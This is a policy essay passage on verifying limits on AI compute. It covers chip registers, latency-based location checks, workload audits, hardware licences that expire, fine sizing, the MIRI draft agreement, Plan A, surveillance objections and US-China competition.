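A chip register would resemble a vehicle register. The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number and first buyer, and every later owner would report selling, moving or scrapping it. Sales records already cover the first step, but they become less reliable with each resale. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET, explains that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Smugglers can divert it at each step.

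One estimate cited there is that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each matched an H100 running at 40% of its peak, together they could perform about 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP a year, over five times the 10^27 cap in the first permit example. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates from the smuggling investigators have detected.

CSET's researchers compared five ways to check a chip's location and found only two that were accurate, secure, verifiable and repeatable. One is to send an inspector, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says governments could do immediately. The other is to time how long the chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within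 1,000 kilometres of the server. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. According to Tavenner, timing still has serious limitations, and inspectors would be needed to follow up.

The United States may soon require such checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to introduce location verification and manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to add the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act targets smuggling, so a domestic permit scheme would still need its own register.

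### Learning what the chips are doing

Cloud providers measure use to charge for it. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days is billed for 720,000 chip-hours. If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, that is about 10^24 FLOP, or one permit of the size used in earlier examples. But the bill would be the same if the chips ran at half that rate, or if they spent the month answering users' questions.

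Export rules already give some providers a reason to look more closely at their customers. Since 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department has required licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. An operator can also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). To comply, the operator has to know who its customers are and roughly how much computing power they use, which a permit regulator would also want to know.

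A developer that owns its chips gets no bill for using them. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and outside customers. Independent auditors would check that the compute they can see is used as claimed, and that the company has no other compute. Lifland argues that almost any rule for slowing development needs both checks, even one that doesn't mention compute. For example, a company required to wait before using a new model internally could run it early on chips the auditors didn't know about.

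Inspectors can begin with ordinary tools such as cameras, power meters and seals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor civilian nuclear sites. The paper also notes that, with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. An inspector could therefore restrict a group of chips to inference by allowing only slow cables between them. That would stop most training on those chips, but they could still generate data for training elsewhere.

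A more precise check would record the traffic on the cables. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which monitoring devices capture evidence of what the chips did, and separate machines with no outside connection evaluate it. The operator declares which programs it ran. Inspectors then repeat parts of the work on the isolated machines and check that the results match the record. Neither country would have to trust the other's chips, and the monitors could be added to existing data centres.

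Inspectors wouldn't need to re-run all of a data centre's computation. If undeclared training took place in 5% of its hours and inspectors re-ran 60 hours chosen at random, they would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of those hours. Random checks only help with data centres that inspectors know about.

Baker, Kulp and Marks identify six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, including features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers, but say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under attack. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down until verification tools are ready. He says he isn't an expert and used AI to help write the post, but his conclusion fits Baker and colleagues' assessment.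 A permit scheme within one country could start with less of this technology, because its regulator can demand records, question employees and prosecute those who lie.

### A licence that runs out

The regulator could also build the limit into the chip. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) uses the term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" for changes to chip design that help governments monitor or control how people use AI hardware.

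One such mechanism would be a renewable licence. The factory would give each chip a protected counter and a way to recognise the regulator's digital signature. The regulator would then sign a licence for that chip alone, covering, say, 10^21 FLOP. The chip would count its operations and, when it reached the limit, stop or slow down sharply until it received another licence. An H100 running at 40% of its peak would need a new one about every 29 days. The chip could check the signature without an internet connection, so the method could also work in a data centre cut off from outside networks for security.

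Licences like these would fit a permit market well. A developer could exchange a 10^24 FLOP permit for 1,000 licences of 10^21 FLOP each. A developer that ran out of permits couldn't keep training on metered chips, so the regulator would no longer have to catch it afterwards.

A simple counter can't distinguish training from inference, however. The regulator would have to require permits for both, or issue free licences for inference and use other checks to ensure nobody used them for training. It would also have to guard its signing key extremely well, because anyone who stole it could issue unlimited licences. The regulator could also switch off a company's computers by refusing it a licence. A short grace period would at least prevent a mistake at the licensing office from shutting down a hospital's AI service.

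No AI chip is known to carry a government licence of this kind. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could resist a capable government trying to cheat in secret, though less secure versions might be ready in months. In 2025 they knew of no significant progress since then.

Older chips are harder to include because they lack the protected counter. A software update could add an ordinary one, but the owner could refuse to install it. The regulator would have to rely on inspectors or externally attached devices. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that governments could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if they already knew where the chips were.

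Old, unmetered chips would soon be a small share of a fast-growing stock, but waiting for that wouldn't solve the problem because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger comes from their absolute number. A country with 10 million of them would have many times the number that OpenAI probably used to train GPT-6 Astra.

### How large the fine must be

When the hardware can't stop a violation, the regulator has to make it unprofitable. If p is the chance of detection and P is the price of the permits a developer avoids buying, a fine F deters a developer that cares only about money when

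p × F > P, or F > P/p

If the probability of detection, p, is 10%, the fine F must exceed P/p, or ten times the price P of the missing permits. The fine can be slightly smaller if the developer must also hand over those permits when caught, as companies in Europe's carbon market do. The developer then pays F + P with probability p, so the fine must exceed P(1 − p)/p, or nine times the price. The table applies both formulas to a run that needs 50 permits at $10 million each.

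| Chance of detection | Fine must exceed | If the developer must also hand over the permits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10 billion | $9.5 billion |
| 10% | $5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 25% | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |

The same arithmetic applies to the fine of $50 million per permit in the earlier example. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is only $5 million per permit, so cheating is profitable when permits cost more than that.

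These figures assume that the developer could have bought the permits. If a ceiling on individual runs or a limit on holdings prevented that, the developer would gain the whole value of the forbidden run by cheating. For a run worth $3 billion in profit, with a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $30 billion to deter cheating. Many companies couldn't pay that. A start-up with $1 billion in assets can't lose more than $1 billion, so even the largest fine would cost it only $100 million on average. The regulator could require a deposit before large runs, hold executives personally liable or exclude offenders from future permit auctions, but raising the chance of detection is more reliable.

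Whistleblowers could help with that, because many people have to know about a large training run. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the US Senate has passed a bill that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected for illegal chip exports. The bill would also protect them from retaliation and require the government to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. If a permit law copied those percentages, a $5 billion fine would earn an employee at least $500 million. Lawmakers might want to cap the reward, but even a small fraction of that amount would make it hard to keep an illegal training run secret.

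Repeated checks also help. If each monthly audit has an independent 10% chance of finding a secret run, ten audits have a 65% chance of finding it. The audits are unlikely to be independent, though, since a run hidden well enough to escape the first will probably escape the rest. Christoph's proposal to combine random audits with penalties that rise for repeat offenders works best against developers that underreport their use of known chips, and is much less effective against hidden chips.

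### When a fine comes too late

A fisher who catches 10 tonnes too many can give up 10 tonnes of next year's quota. A developer that trains a forbidden model can hand over permits later, but the model still exists. The regulator can order the company to delete it, but can't be sure that nobody has kept a copy.

A fine based on the permit price also ignores the harm. If a forbidden model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $100 billion, two hundred times the $500 million the developer saved on permits. No company could pay a fine that reflected both that harm and the low odds of detection. A fine also doesn't deter a developer who expects the model to bring enough money or power to make the penalty irrelevant, or a government that no court can force to pay.

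For the most dangerous runs, the regulator has to act before or during training. A secret run that takes four months can start and finish between two inspections six months apart. Monthly inspections would give the regulator a chance to stop it with at least three months of work left. Approval requirements and chips that won't run without a licence can act before training starts. Fines work better for ordinary overuse, such as when a developer uses 103 units with permits for 100.

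### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, published one of the most detailed verification schemes, a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each would have a veto. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

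Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or about 50 A100s by the draft's measure, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would be affected. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, assuming 8-bit training at half the chips' peak rate. Someone who owned no more than that could therefore train small models without monitoring, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow.

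Each country would have 120 days to find its larger groups of chips and submit a register of their locations, types, serial numbers and connections. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving a chip. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. This rule would also suit a retirement condition. If inspectors couldn't verify what a group of chips was doing, the chips would have to be switched off.

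According to the draft, chips are harder to find in smaller groups, and the 16-chip limit is likely to be a challenge. Better algorithms would add to the difficulty. If the computation needed to train a given model falls by two-thirds each year, the limit would have to drop from 16 chips to about five after one year and about two after two years to give the same protection. This is one reason the agreement would also restrict research on AI methods, a restriction that goes well beyond what a permit scheme requires.

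The MIRI draft agreement limits the size of each training run but has no tradable permits or cap on total compute. Its inspectors mainly need to confirm that no large run is taking place. The same register and inspections could support a permit market, but inspectors would also have to measure how much of its allowance each developer had used.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and to delay superintelligence until 2040. Development continues slowly and in public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

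Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections. Customers would need permission to resell their chips, and data centres would have to show they were secure against cyberattack. Data centres that trained models would publish basic facts such as the size of each training run, and would have to be able to prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, software in the chips would let either country halt the chips' work at any time.

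Inspectors have a harder job under Plan A than under the MIRI draft because training continues. They must check what happens inside large training runs, and the tools for this are the least mature. The halting software would also have to be secure against everyone except the two governments, and each government would have to accept that its rival could stop its AI industry. The plan calls the result "mutually assured compute destruction". A national permit scheme could omit this feature because the regulator already has legal power over the companies it supervises.

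### The surveillance objection

When Plan A appeared, several critics said that tracking chips would lead to an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that governments already regulate other goods this way. His main comparison is with controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can search. These rules cause paperwork and occasional shortages, but Xanax costs only about $14 a month, and most people never notice the system.

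Alexander adds that the rules wouldn't apply to ordinary laptops and phones. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. He guesses that registration would raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent, which the general fall in the cost of computing would soon outweigh. He does accept one real loss of freedom: after 2030, the plan would stop large companies from producing new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

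The comparison is convincing for registers and inspections of chip factories. It is weaker for a tight cap, which would make evasion much more profitable. At the illustrative price of $10 million per permit, the permits to run a single H100 for a year would cost $125,000, about seven times the chip's yearly rent at December 2025 prices. Alexander himself mentions the raids and searches that followed the ban on cocaine. If a cap made unregistered computing this valuable, it could create pressure for similarly intrusive enforcement.

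An auditor who re-runs a company's work to check what its chips computed could learn the company's trade secrets or see its users' data. Running these checks on isolated machines that report only whether the work matched its declaration would reduce this risk, as would strict limits on what the regulator may keep and share.

Governments have the same worry about each other. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Inspections could show that a tremor wasn't a bomb, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. The article predicts that AI will make the problem worse, because better analysis lets inspectors both detect more cheating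 and infer more secrets from the same data. A country that regulates only its own companies avoids that dispute but has to deal with rivals that have no cap.

### A cap in only one country

The first risk of a national cap is that training moves abroad. With permits at $125,000 per H100 a year, a developer could pay several times the normal rent for chips in a country without a cap and still save money. A government could respond by requiring its own companies to hold permits wherever they train. The Commerce Department's November rule is a partial model because it depends on where the customer has its headquarters as well as where the chips are. But companies can move their headquarters, and the permit requirement wouldn't cover foreign developers training abroad.

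The larger worry is that rivals will keep developing AI. *Introducing Plan A* describes analysts who insist that China would continue its research if the United States slowed alone. josefely (2026) uses game theory in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* to argue that a slowdown by one country doesn't work. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped completely, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

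In December 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk argued that Chinese developers would have less to learn from if American developers slowed down, so China might not keep advancing at the same speed. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already tested and buy specialised training data after its price has fallen. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about six to seven months, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work.

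The estimate builds on work by the think tank IFP. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, based on past trends. IFP estimates that Chinese developers close about half of that gap by training on the outputs of American models. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead under limits on compute, but probably not all of it. Longer delays before release might even preserve the lead, but they wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies.

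A rough calculation shows why the type of limit matters. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three months of the lead. Halving American compute once would therefore shorten the lead by about three months, and cutting it by three-quarters would shorten it by about six and a half, nearly all of the present gap. These figures don't count what China would lose by having less to copy. But if a permanent cap held American compute constant while China's doubled every year, the compute advantage would disappear in four years. ChinaTalk's argument supports a moderate or temporary national cap better than a fixed one. The estimates rest on little direct evidence of how much Chinese developers gain from American work, and nobody has observed what happens when the leader slows down.

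An agreement with China would avoid much of this problem, but in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) judges a sweeping deal to slow AI unlikely and sees more room for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. IFP recommends using the American government's AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures in the meantime. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

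Salib's point would affect how two countries divided a joint cap. If American developers used 160 units and Chinese ones 10, a cap of 85 divided by current use would give them 80 and 5, and China would stay just as far behind. An equal split would give each country 42.5 units, but China would have chips for only 10. If it sold the other 32.5 to American developers at $10 million each, it would earn $325 million but remain in second place, because the Americans could then use 75 units. If the permits couldn't cross the border, total training would fall to 52.5 units until China obtained more chips, which American export controls are designed to prevent.
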